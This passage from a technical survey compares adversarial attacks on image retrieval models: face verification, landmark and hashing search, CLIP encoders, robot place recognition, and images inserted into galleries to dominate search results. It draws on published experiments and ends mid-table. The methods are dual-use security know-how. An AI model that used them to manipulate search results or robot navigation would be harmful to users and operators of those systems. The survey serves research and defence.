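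The size of the advantage still depends on how the classification attack is run. Against a stronger re-identification model with a clean R@1 of 92.7%, the two iterative classification attacks reduced R@1 only to about 73% at a budget of 16/255. A single large step with a classification loss reduced it to 37.1%, close to the 34.0% of the opposite-direction attack. Testing only the iterative versions would therefore have shown a gap of nearly 40 points instead of 3.

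Bai and colleagues report the widest gap between the two kinds of perturbation. They perturbed gallery images on Market-1501 at a budget of 5/255. An iterative classification attack reduced the mAP of their ResNet-50 model from 77.5% to 52.9%. Using the same optimiser to increase the distance between gallery images and query images of the same person reduced mAP to 0.4%. The average distance between matching images rose from 0.80 to 1.42.

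Zheng and colleagues found a gap of only about 5 points of mAP at a budget of 4/255, also with a ResNet-50 and the same dataset. The loss can't easily explain such a large difference between the two papers. Bai and colleagues gave the attacker the query photos later used to score the system, and perturbed every gallery photo of the person against them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the attacker altered one query and knew nothing about the gallery. Much of the 52-point gap probably comes from the extra knowledge Bai and colleagues gave the attacker.

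An attack on distances can also be less effective if the system measures distance differently. Bai and colleagues tested Euclidean distance and a learned distance that accounts for correlations between the embedding's coordinates. Perturbations made for either did less damage when the system used the other. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) later called attacks designed for classifiers "inevitably suboptimal" on re-identification models, for the same reason as Bai and colleagues.

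### The same comparison under transfer

These three papers tested transfer only with their ranking or distance losses, so they don't show whether the advantage holds on a model the attacker has not seen. It might not, because a loss that closely fits one network's distances can also fit peculiarities of that network. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when comparing optimisers. The plain iterative method did the most damage to the surrogate, but a version with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, usually transferred better.

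Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, made this comparison for face recognition. They trained four copies of a 50-layer network with an ordinary classification loss, each on a different public face dataset. They paired 100 source faces with 100 target faces, giving 10,000 pairs of different people, and altered each source photo by at most 10/255 to make it match the target person. An attack succeeded if the pair passed a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%.

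For the classification loss, they pushed the source photo towards the training identity that the surrogate assigned to the target photo. For the embedding loss, they reduced the distance between the two photos' embeddings. Both attacks took about 13 steps. The table shows the success rate of each surrogate's perturbations, averaged over the other three models.

| Surrogate's training photos | Classification loss | Embedding loss |
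|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| IMDb-Face | 2.9% | 19.8% |
| VGGFace2 | 25.3% | 50.7% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 15.1% | 33.1% |

The embedding loss outperformed the classification loss in all twelve pairings of surrogate and target, by a factor of about 2 to 8. It also did better in all twelve when the attacker took a single step. Zhong and Deng suggest that training identities are poor labels for people outside the training set, and that the embedding spaces of two face models are more alike than their lists of classes.

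The target photos came from VGGFace2, so the surrogate trained on that dataset had probably seen many of the target people, and its labels for them would have been meaningful. Its classification attacks were by far the most successful of the four, which fits the explanation about labels. The embedding loss still doubled the success rate, which suggests that poor labels are only part of the problem.

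The four models in this experiment had the same architecture and training loss, and the test was one-to-one verification, with no gallery to rank. The winning loss pulled one embedding towards another and was neither a triplet nor a list-wise loss. The result therefore supports attacking embeddings instead of classes under transfer, but it doesn't establish that a ranking objective transfers better than a simple push or pull on the embedding. Even with full access to the model, the list-wise loss beat the triplet loss by at most 4 points, so differences between models could easily outweigh that advantage under transfer.

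Other changes to the attack can matter more than the loss. Changing the loss to target embeddings instead of classes raised the average success rate across the twelve pairings from 11% to 28%. Zhong and Deng then randomly disabled small parts of the surrogate at each step, which raised it to 63%, although that version also ran for up to 1,500 steps.

### A classifier's weights as the surrogate

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the surrogate's weights separately from that of its architecture. They attacked the AlexNet and VGG-16 landmark models with generalised-mean pooling, and the attacker knew the architecture but not the parameters. They made perturbations on three surrogates with the same architecture as the target: one with random weights, one trained only to classify ImageNet photos, and a distilled copy trained to reproduce the target's rankings.

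| Surrogate | Drop on AlexNet model | Drop on VGG-16 model |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet classifier | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Distilled copy | 39.7% | 44.7% |
| The target itself | 56.9% | 63.7% |

The control with random weights shows that a shared architecture alone contributes almost nothing to the attack. The ImageNet classifier, though never trained to compare landmarks, caused about half the damage of an attack with full access. Its perturbations also did more damage than those from retrieval models of a different architecture, which caused drops of only 11% to 22% on the same two targets.

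The developers of these landmark models started from the ImageNet weights and fine-tuned them on landmark photos, so the results don't show that classifiers in general make good surrogates for search engines. Fine-tuning can leave many of a network's internal filters nearly unchanged, so a pattern that excites those filters in the original ImageNet classifier may also excite them in the landmark model. Two networks trained from separate random starts don't have this connection, even if their architectures are identical.

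The experiments lack a control using a second ImageNet classifier of the same architecture, trained from a new random initialization. If its perturbations had worked equally well, that would be evidence that classifiers and retrieval models learn similar features. If they had worked much less well, the shared starting weights would explain most of the effect. Without this control, the 33% and 29% measure transfer from a classifier to models initialized with its weights.

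That is still a realistic threat, since many developers start from public weights and an attacker may guess which ones. The distilled copy differs because Li and colleagues built it from the target's rankings.

### Attacks on shared foundation models

Building on shared weights has become more common with vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge image collections and reused for many tasks. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested how far fine-tuning protects such a model. They computed perturbations on the public weights of three foundation models and tried them on versions they had fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photos.

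The attack's success depended on the kind of fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small additional matrices, classified only 5% to 16% of images correctly under attack on a ten-class test. When Pulfer and colleagues retrained all the weights, accuracy under attack was 76% to 92%. A shared origin therefore helps an attacker much more when fine-tuning has hardly changed the weights.

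These figures seem at odds with the 29% and 33% drops on the landmark models, which remained vulnerable after fine-tuning. However, the experiments differ in architecture, perturbation type and task. A perturbation is also less likely to change the result of a ten-class test than that of a search through a crowded gallery. Pulfer and colleagues did not measure retrieval after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a fully retrained search model would be as well protected.

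Pulfer and colleagues mainly compared attacks that use different losses. A task-specific attack computes its loss through the classifier or other component that developers add on top of the foundation model. A task-agnostic attack ignores that component and lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings, after subtracting the average embedding of a set of images. Zheng and colleagues used essentially the same push away from the clean query. Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 steps within a budget of 8/255 and set all attacks to the same overall distortion, a typical pixel change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

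They tested the attacks on the smallest version of DINOv2, a foundation model trained without labels. The tasks were image classification and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and computes one vector for each, plus a summary vector for the whole image.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
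| Through the classifier | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Through the segmentation component | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| On the summary vector | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| On the patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The classifier attack also damaged segmentation, about as much as the task-agnostic attack on the summary vector did. On the next larger version of DINOv2 it did more damage, leaving a segmentation score of 14.1%, compared with 23.5% after the task-agnostic attack. The segmentation attack was much less harmful to classification. So a classification loss can disturb the whole embedding when the attacker has full access to a good general network. Which of the network's output vectors the loss acts on may matter as much as whether the loss involves classes.

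For retrieval, Pulfer and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2 on the revised Oxford landmark photos. On the medium-difficulty queries, the task-agnostic attack cut mAP from 67.3% to 1.1% on the smallest model and from 72.9% to 7.5% on the largest. mAP also collapsed almost completely on the easy and hard queries, with the largest model again slightly more robust. An attack that simply shifts the embedding is therefore enough to ruin retrieval when the attacker has full access to the model. The retrieval test included no classification attack or ranking loss, so it cannot show whether the task-agnostic attack is more effective than those alternatives.

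Neither type of attack transferred well. Pulfer and colleagues tried every pairing of 18 foundation models and averaged the damage over classification and segmentation. Attacks were more likely to transfer between different sizes of a model trained with the same method, but even then the results were inconsistent. They rarely transferred between training methods, and no clear pattern explained the exceptions. In these experiments, the choice between a class-based and an embedding-based loss mattered less than the choice of surrogate.

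The earlier *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) made perturbations on fourteen pretrained encoders and tested them on both classification and retrieval. The attacker knew neither the pretraining data nor the data of the later task, but did have the encoder. "Downstream-agnostic" therefore means that the attacker doesn't know how the network will be used, which is a much easier condition for an attack than not knowing the network.

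### When classification is itself a search

The distinction between the two losses is less clear in models that embed both images and text. CLIP, for example, can classify a photo by choosing the candidate class name whose embedding is closest to the photo's. This is a nearest-neighbour search with the class names as the gallery. A perturbation that moves the image embedding far enough can disrupt both this classification and caption retrieval.

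*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested its perturbations on classification and search against nine CLIP encoders. It reported stronger results than the competing methods on both tasks for all nine encoders. The comparison excluded cases where a competing method's surrogate was also the target. The results suggest that a perturbation can transfer well between these models without being specific to classification or search, although all the target encoders were variants of CLIP.

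Two more comparisons from 2025 tested attacks on the image encoder alone against methods evaluated on retrieval between images and captions. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) made perturbations on CLIP and tested them on two other image-text models, ALBEF and TCL. SGA, the strongest of the established methods, beat the paper's own embedding loss by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, measured by attack success on the top-ranked result. No attack exceeded 11% on this measure, and the paper describes the absolute damage to retrieval as relatively low.

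*VEAttack* (2025) reported much higher scores for the same established method on ALBEF than the other paper did, with 22.4% against 3.9% for finding captions and 34.6% against 7.7% for finding images. The two experiments must have differed in more than the loss, perhaps in budget or image processing, so their scores can't be ranked together. *VEAttack*'s own method, which attacks only the image encoder, reached 35.4% and 48.8% after its surrogate was replaced with a version of CLIP hardened against attacks. It surpassed SGA, but SGA used the ordinary CLIP surrogate, so the gain may come from the surrogate's weights and not the loss.

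Recent results differ on whether perturbations made for retrieval also harm other tasks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reused adversarial examples made for image-text retrieval without further optimisation. Accuracy at locating the part of an image that a phrase describes fell from 58.5% to 44.3%, and a standard score for generated captions fell from 133.3 to 56.3. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), universal perturbations made for the same kind of retrieval transferred notably less well to both tasks. These results may not contradict each other, because a single perturbation that has to work on every image is less adaptable than one computed for each image, and the second experiment also changed the dataset between making the perturbation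 and testing it.

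## Transfer between image retrieval models

A loss that damages rankings is of little use to an attacker whose surrogate model has too little in common with the target. Researchers use a transfer matrix to measure how much the two models need to have in common. The matrix has a row for each surrogate and a column for each target, and each cell gives the damage that perturbations made on the surrogate do to the target. On the diagonal, the surrogate and target are the same model, so those cells give the damage when the attacker has full access to the target.

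In most of the experiments below, the attacker has not seen the gallery either, but surrogate and target often learned from the same photos.

### Landmark search across three networks

Li and colleagues (2018) tested how universal perturbations transfer among six landmark retrieval models, built from three networks with two kinds of pooling each. They added the list-wise perturbation made on each model to the queries for all six. The table groups the results by network and gives average drop rates. Where the surrogate and target use the same network, the average covers only pairs with different pooling.

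| Surrogate | AlexNet target | VGG-16 target | ResNet-101 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 36.6% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| VGG-16 | 15.5% | 63.2% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 15.1% | 22.4% | 63.1% |

The average drop was 61% with full access. It was 54% when only the pooling method changed, with individual results between 35% and 68%, and 16% when the network changed. The best result between two different networks was 24%, well below the worst result between two versions of the same network.

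The choice between maximum and generalised-mean pooling matters little because both summarise the same channels. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each channel, and generalised-mean pooling takes an average that favours large values, so a perturbation that weakens a channel's strongest responses lowers both. The perturbation made on ResNet-101 with generalised-mean pooling cut the scores of the maximum-pooling version by 67.9%, more than the 62.6% cut by the perturbation made on that version itself. The diagonal of a transfer matrix is therefore not an upper limit, since it gives only the damage that one run of one attack did with full access.

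The two versions of each network also started from the same ImageNet weights and were trained on the same 120,000 landmark photos. The 54% figure therefore measures transfer between closely related models, and an independently trained ResNet-101 could be much harder to fool.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Each row of a transfer table shows one perturbation tested on different targets, and each column compares surrogates on the same target. Columns are therefore the better guide to which surrogate an attacker should choose. But a column doesn't show how fragile the target is. If any faint noise lowers a model's score by 10%, every surrogate will seem to transfer to it.

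Li and colleagues' matrix has no control with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the damage is transfer. The closest substitute is their test on one AlexNet and one VGG-16 model, where surrogates with random weights did far less damage than other trained networks, so some damage does carry over between networks. They ran no equivalent test on the ResNet-101 models, whose results include the lowest value in the matrix, 7.6%, so it is unclear how much of that figure is transfer.

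The six models also use only three networks, all convolutional, so the 24 cells in which surrogate and target use different networks are less varied evidence than they appear. The four test sets are the original and corrected versions of the same two photo collections, and the original versions have 55 queries each, so small differences between cells, such as 15.1% and 15.5%, are not meaningful.

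The models' shared training history probably raises the cross-network figures, so a search engine trained on other data might be affected less. But a single universal perturbation is a weak attack, and a stronger one made with the same surrogate might do more damage. The threat to an unknown system could therefore be higher or lower than the 16% average.

Image size can weaken an attack even if the attacker has the right network. Li and colleagues randomly resized their photos to between 256 and 1,024 pixels during optimisation and got drops of 57% and 64% on the AlexNet and VGG-16 models with generalised-mean pooling. When they optimised at a single size, the drops were only 17% to 30%. A low figure in a transfer matrix may therefore come from careless handling of image size rather than differences between the networks.

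### Perturbations from a trained generator

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, trained a second network, the generator, to produce a different perturbation for each query in a single pass. The generator learns from unlabelled photos. Its loss combines a penalty for visible change, a term that rewards natural-looking images, and a term that pushes the perturbed query away from the clean one:

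$$L=\max\big(0,\ d(f(x),f(x'))+m-d(f(x),f(\tilde x))\big)$$

Here x is the clean query, x̃ the perturbed one, and x′ the image in the training batch whose embedding is farthest from that of x. The loss reaches zero when x̃ is farther from x in embedding space than x′ is, by a margin m of 1.

Zhao and colleagues built their matrix from VGG-16 and ResNet-101, each with three pooling methods, and tested it on the Paris photos. The table shows their mAP results as drop rates and omits cases where the surrogate and target are the same model.

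| Surrogate | VGG-16 targets | ResNet-101 targets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68–82% | 47–64% |
| ResNet-101 | 33–50% | 57–70% |

The damage across networks is two to three times what Li and colleagues found for the same two networks, partly because each query gets its own perturbation and partly because the perturbations can be larger. The limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets a colour value change by about 25 out of 255, compared with at most 16 in the experiments described so far.

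The two matrices also differ on which network is the better surrogate. Perturbations made on VGG-16 transferred better to ResNet-101 than the reverse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but slightly worse in Li and colleagues'. An explanation based on architecture alone would have to account for both results, so they give little support to a rule such as "attack from the simpler network".

Zhao and colleagues tested random noise at the same level as their perturbations. On the Paris photos, the noise changed the mAP of five of the six models by less than 0.01 and lowered the sixth from 0.907 to 0.865, whereas the transferred perturbations lowered the scores of the same models by at least a third. The control was useful because the same kind of noise cut the mAP of one of their person re-identification models from 0.722 to 0.537.

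They also write that the target's architecture could remain a black box to the generator. The generator doesn't need the design details, but its training loss contains the target's embedding, so training it by gradient descent requires gradients through the target network. Only the cells with a different surrogate and target represent an attacker without that access. Where those two also used different networks, mAP on the Paris photos stayed between 0.32 and 0.53, so retrieval still worked, but badly.

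### Retrieving a chosen image from an unseen network

The attacks above succeed if they move the query's embedding almost anywhere away from its matches. Tolias and colleagues set the harder goal of making a picture of a flower return the search results of a hidden target photo. They optimised the flower on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, then used it to search with VGG-16, which was not used in the optimisation. The table gives mAP in percentage points for four photo collections. The last column shows how much mAP the same queries lost on AlexNet, one of the two surrogates.

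| Collection | VGG-16, real query | VGG-16, disguised query | Loss on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (revised) | 38.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Paris (revised) | 54.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Holidays | 85.7 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| Copydays | 80.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

The perturbed flower image worked almost perfectly on the networks used to make it but failed on a third, VGG-16. Tolias and colleagues set the penalty on visible change to zero for this test, so a small perturbation budget can't explain the failure. VGG-16 probably still represented the image as a flower.

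They conclude that transfer to new networks is much harder in retrieval than in classification. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tests only one unseen network and the attack's goal is more demanding than changing a label. An attack that aims at one point in the target's embedding space requires that point to have a similar location in the source and target networks' spaces, while an attack that only pushes the query away from its matches can succeed when the spaces are much less similar, as the generator's results show.

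The same paper measured how much the attack weakens when the attacker knows the network but not the rest of the system. On AlexNet, matching the histogram of each channel's values lost at most 0.8 points of mAP under any of five pooling methods. Many retrieval systems also apply whitening, a learned adjustment that evens out the embedding's coordinates. When the image size matched, the attack reached an mAP of 47.3 under whitening the attacker didn't know about, compared with 47.5 for the real query. An unexpected image size weakened the attack more. When the ResNet-18 system shrank images to 512 pixels, the disguised queries lost 5 to 12 points even with blurring during the optimisation, and 11 to 21 points without it. When the attacker didn't know the network, the loss was 35 to 73 points.

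### Search with binary codes

Large search systems often shorten embeddings to save storage and time. A hashing model turns an image into a code of perhaps 32 bits, each either +1 or −1, and the system ranks gallery images by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. For codes h and h′ with K bits,

$$d_H(h,h')=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(K-h\cdot h')$$

Two 12-bit codes that differ in three positions have an inner product of 9 − 3 = 6, so their Hamming distance is (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The function that converts a real number to +1 or −1 has no useful gradient, so training and attacks replace it with a smooth function. A perturbation affects the search only if it flips at least one bit.

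Much of the work on attacking image retrieval models studies targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a label and tries to make the query return images with that label. These attacks are usually scored by targeted mAP, which treats images with the attacker's label as the correct results, so a higher score means a stronger attack.

An attack called DHTA, published in 2020, builds an "anchor code" by a bit-by-bit vote over the codes of several gallery images with the chosen label, nine in the main experiments. It then moves the query's code towards the anchor code. A method from 2021 trains one network to produce a representative code, or prototype, for each label, then trains a generator that turns a photo and a label into a perturbed photo in one pass.

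A comparison of the two used web photos from NUS-WIDE and six hashing models, built from AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with 12 or 32 bits each. Many photos share popular labels, so even an unaltered query has a targeted mAP of 53% to 56%. The table gives the average gain over this baseline in percentage points.

| Attack | Same model | Same network, other code length | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
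| DHTA | 17.3 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Prototype generator | 21.4 | 18.6 | 6.9 |

Changing the code length weakens transfer only a little, as changing the pooling did in landmark search, but changing the network weakens it a great deal. When perturbations made on the 32-bit AlexNet model were tested on the 12-bit VGG-11 model, the generator raised the targeted mAP by 8.84 points, from 55.51% to 64.35%, and DHTA raised it by 0.47 points.

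DHTA's results on other networks are indistinguishable from no transfer. They ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.4, and random noise alone shifted the score of the 12-bit VGG-11 model by 1.3 points. The generator gained 3.9 to 10.3 points in each of the 24 pairings of different networks, about a third of its average gain with full access.

Some of this advantage may come from larger perturbations. On NUS-WIDE, the generator's typical pixel change was about 4.8 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 2.0 for DHTA. Because the perturbation sizes weren't matched, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the prototypes from that of a larger change. The generator may also transfer better because it learns from thousands of photos and can't tailor its output to the surrogate's response to any single one.

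DHTA was also tested with labels that the hashing model had not seen in training, which is closer to an open label set. With full access to a model trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the attack reached a targeted mAP of 64% to 82% for labels from those classes and 37% to 55% for labels from ten new ones. The model had learned features general enough to place images of a new class near one another, so the vote still produced a usable anchor code.

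### Large pools of CLIP encoders

Newer search systems often use encoders trained on pairs of images and captions, such as CLIP. Many versions of CLIP are public, so an attacker can collect dozens of surrogates. *X-Transfer Attacks* used pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders to compute universal perturbations on ImageNet photos with a budget of 12/255. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings. Averaging the similarities instead of the embeddings allows a pool to include encoders with different embedding lengths.

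Calculating gradients on 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the method picks 4, 8 or 16 of them each time, depending on the size of the pool. It chooses the encoders with the highest scores, where the score of encoder i is

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of the encoder's loss, which is high if the perturbation has not yet fooled that encoder. n_i is the number of times the method has chosen this encoder, and n is the total number of choices so far. If n is 100, an encoder with an R_i of 0.9 and 25 earlier choices scores 1.51, and one with an R_i of 0.2 and 4 earlier choices scores 1.72, so the method chooses the less-used one.

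*X-Transfer Attacks* reports that the selection rule is not the main reason for the method's success and that transfer improves as the pool grows. A larger pool should help because a pattern that disturbs dozens of encoders can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Most of the small matrices above cover one surrogate at a time, so they may understate what an attacker with many surrogates could do.

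The retrieval test in that work matches images with captions, and its targets were all CLIP encoders, so it covers differences in architecture and training data within one training method. Search among photos is also a different test, because a perturbation that separates a photo from its caption might leave the photo close to other pictures of the same object.

Training the surrogate on perturbed images may also help. *VEAttack*, the 2025 attack on CLIP's image encoder, transferred better to another image-text model with such a surrogate. This result also comes from search between images and captions. Transfer may improve because this training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns, so an attack has to alter stronger features, which other networks are more likely to use.

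Neither result provides much evidence about whether an attack made on CLIP would transfer to a target trained differently. The perturbations that Pulfer and colleagues made on single surrogates rarely transferred between training methods.

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders used in image search, OpenCLIP and Amazon's Titan, to find out which image alterations make good software tests. They altered queries with ten types of technique, including adversarial perturbation, and counted how often the search returned an image from the wrong category. They report that simulated weather and SaSPA, a method that generates new versions of a photo, caused the most failures while keeping images realistic.

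None of their four measures compares surrogates with targets, so their ranking of techniques is not evidence for or against transfer to these encoders. A failure counts as transfer only if the adversarial perturbation that caused it came from a different model.

### Place recognition

Some robots find their position with place recognition systems, which retrieve geo-tagged photos. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, tested eight attacks on such systems. The attacks leave the camera image unchanged and overwrite part of the query's features with a constant, random values, values from an earlier query, or values from a stored reference image. Each of these four types has one version that scatters the changes and one that concentrates them in a patch. An attacker who can copy stored features needs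 access to the system's data but no surrogate model, so these experiments do not measure transfer.

Malone and colleagues also separately tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full budget in a single step. They point out a difficulty that doesn't arise when attacking classifiers. Place recognition models usually train on triplets, and an attacker who doesn't know where a photo was taken has to choose the matching and non-matching images from the model's own first guess. If that guess is wrong, the attack may push the query away from the wrong place.

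Kira and colleagues report that models based on NetVLAD, AP-GeM and DINOv2 were vulnerable to FGSM perturbations transferred from another model, but less so than to copied features. The comparison is uneven because copying changes the features directly, while FGSM has to change them through the image. FGSM also takes a single step, which is one of the weakest ways to use a gradient, so the result may understate what a multi-step attack could do.

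Kira and colleagues attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two accurate place recognition models, with full access to each model, 20 steps and a budget of 1/255. On four test sets, R@1 fell to zero for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2% for BoQ. Both models build on the same version of DINOv2 and were trained on the same street photos. They differ mainly in the layer that combines the patch vectors into one embedding. The landmark results suggest that perturbations might transfer well between two such models, but Kira and colleagues did not test this, since they computed every attack on the model under test.

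## Attacks that promote inserted images in search results

Someone who wants to advertise a product through image search usually can't alter other people's queries, but they can add a picture to the gallery, for instance by listing an item on a marketplace or posting an image that a search engine will collect. If they perturb the picture well enough, it will rank near the top of unrelated searches. The attacker hasn't seen those searches and may not know the embedding model.

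### Ranking one image ahead of the rest

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, call this a candidate attack. Let c be the attacker's image, Q a set of queries and X the gallery. The image comes first for every query if

$$d(q,c) < d(q,x)\quad\text{for every } q\in Q \text{ and every other } x\in X$$

Ten queries and a gallery of 60,000 images give about 600,000 inequalities, and a small perturbation can rarely satisfy them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace each inequality with a hinge that measures how far it fails. With c′ for the perturbed image, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to minimise

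$$L_{\text{raise}}=\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{q\in Q}\max\big(0,\ d(c',q)-d(x,q)\big)$$

To lower an image's rank, the attacker swaps the two distances.

The perturbation changes only d(q,c′), because the queries and the other gallery images are fixed. For a given query, every hinge term above zero therefore has the same gradient, and the query's weight in the total gradient is proportional to the number of gallery images still ahead of the perturbed image. If 3,000 images are ahead for one query and 100 for another, the first query has 30 times the weight. Once the perturbed image ranks first for a query, that query no longer contributes to the gradient, so the image may end up only slightly ahead of the next one.

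The best position for an inserted image can also differ between queries. Suppose embeddings lie in a plane, with the first query at 0 degrees and its match at 10, and the second query at 60 degrees and its match at 50. To rank first for both queries, an inserted image would have to lie within 10 degrees of each, which is impossible. At 0 degrees, it ranks first for the first query and third for the second. At 30 degrees, it ranks second for both. The average rank is 2 either way, but the sum of the hinges is 0.98 at 0 degrees and 0.69 at 30 degrees, so a lower loss doesn't always mean a better average rank.

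The query attack by Zhou and colleagues includes a term that keeps other results in place, but their attack on gallery images does not. Perturbing the query changes its distance to every gallery image, whereas perturbing one gallery image leaves the others in the same order and can shift each by at most one place.

### Rank changes with full access to the model

Zhou and colleagues report rank as a percentage of the gallery, with 0% at the top and 100% at the bottom. To test moving an image up the results, they picked images and queries at random, so the average rank before the attack was 50%. To test moving an image down, they picked queries from the 1% of images closest to the attacked one, and the average rank started at about 2%. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and product photos from eBay (Stanford Online Products). The table gives average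 ranks after the attack. Perturbation budgets are shares of the full pixel range, so 0.01 is about 2.6/255 and 0.3 is about 77/255.

| Images | Budget | Raised, 1 query | Raised, 10 queries | Lowered, 1 query | Lowered, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.03 | 33.4% | 43.9% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Digits | 0.1 | 12.7% | 30.0% | 15.4% | 14.7% |
| Digits | 0.3 | 2.1% | 17.9% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
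| Clothes | 0.03 | 19.7% | 35.6% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Clothes | 0.1 | 3.7% | 22.7% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Products | 0.01 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Products | 0.06 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On product photos, the smallest perturbation budget was enough to bring an image to the top of the results for one chosen query. With ten queries, the average rank was 2.6%, and a budget six times as large improved it only to 1.5%. In a gallery of 60,000 images, 1.5% is about position 900, which few shoppers would reach. This test is harder than a seller's real task, though, because ten random queries have little in common and a seller would choose related ones.

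The number of queries made almost no difference to attacks that lowered an image's rank. All the queries in that test were close to the attacked image, and therefore fairly close to one another, so moving the image away from one query also moved it away from the others.

Zhou and colleagues measured these ranks on the same queries they used to compute the perturbation. The results therefore show how well one image can rank for those queries, but not whether the effect carries over to new ones.

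### New images and new models

The same paper also tests "unseen" examples, which are new gallery images rather than new queries. Zhou and colleagues computed a single universal perturbation on 5% of the digit images and added it to a different 5%. It raised the first group's rank from 50% to 18.1% and the second's to 18.5%. They suggest the perturbation carried over so well because images of the same digit vary little.

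They also tested transfer to unseen models, using three networks trained on the digits: LeNet, ResNet-18 and a network with two convolutional layers. They perturbed each image to raise its rank for one query, with a budget of 0.3. The average rank before the attack was again 50%, and the table gives the averages after it.

| Surrogate | LeNet target | Two-layer target | ResNet-18 target |
|---|---|---|---|
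| LeNet | 16.6% | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| Two-layer network | 28.6% | 2.1% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 24.4% | 27.0% | 2.2% |

The perturbations moved the images in the right direction on every unseen network, but not far enough to be useful. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the set, so an image ranked at 24% is behind more images than any two digits have combined. Attacks that lower an image's rank were also much weaker under transfer. Perturbations made on LeNet or the two-layer network moved images from about 2% to 9–10% on the other networks, compared with 64% and 94% on the networks used to make them. An image at 9% probably still ranks among pictures of its own digit.

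These results come from tiny grey images, with a perturbation budget several times larger than is usual for photos. Zhou and colleagues give no equivalent figures for the product photos, where the attack with full access to the model was strongest.

### Adversarial hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, some points are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Search engineers know these points as hubs, because they turn up in results for unrelated queries. Zhang, Fnu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, make them on purpose. They take about 100 sample queries, scale each embedding to length one and average them:

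$$m=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{f(q)}{\|f(q)\|}$$

They then perturb an image to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and m. If the image embedding has length one, its dot product with m is exactly its average cosine similarity to the sample queries, so moving it towards m brings it closer to the queries on average. Unlike the candidate attack, this method needs no gallery images and keeps optimizing the similarity after the image ranks first for a query.

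Their main test used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 photos from MS COCO, a public set of captioned pictures. The attacker used 100 of the captions. The embedding model was ImageBind, which handles images, text, audio and other inputs. With a budget of 16/255, a typical adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub.

The hub reduced the share of captions with a correct photo in first place from 48.4% to 10.9%, but it reduced the share of correct photos in the first ten results only from 81.0% to 79.8%. With a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, the hub was still the top result for 62.8% of captions.

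These captions were new to the attacker but came from the same collection as the samples. Zhang and colleagues also made hubs from other datasets' captions and tested them on the MS COCO captions. Hubs made from video captions were the top result for 35.8% of queries, those from descriptions of sounds for 10.6%, and those from text about bird species for 4.8%. A randomly placed photo would be the top result for 0.02%. The attack therefore transfers to unseen queries, but it loses more than half its effect when the attacker only has roughly similar queries.

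An attacker can also target one topic. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters and made hubs for individual clusters. These hubs ranked first for all the captions in their cluster and for 8.6% of captions overall. A hub made for the captions containing a particular word ranked first for 28.6% of them and for only 0.2% overall. The attacker had every targeted caption in both tests, so neither measures transfer to unseen queries.

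### Searching with a photo instead of a caption

Zhang and colleagues tested search by image on photos of 200 bird species, with one photo of each species in the gallery. They gave the attacker 100 sample queries and full access to the model. Without an attack, the first two models in the table, ImageBind and a CLIP model built on a vision transformer (ViT), are much more accurate than the other two. The CLIP models come from the open-source collection OpenCLIP.

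| Model | Clean R@1 | Hub ranked first | Hub in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 59.5% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
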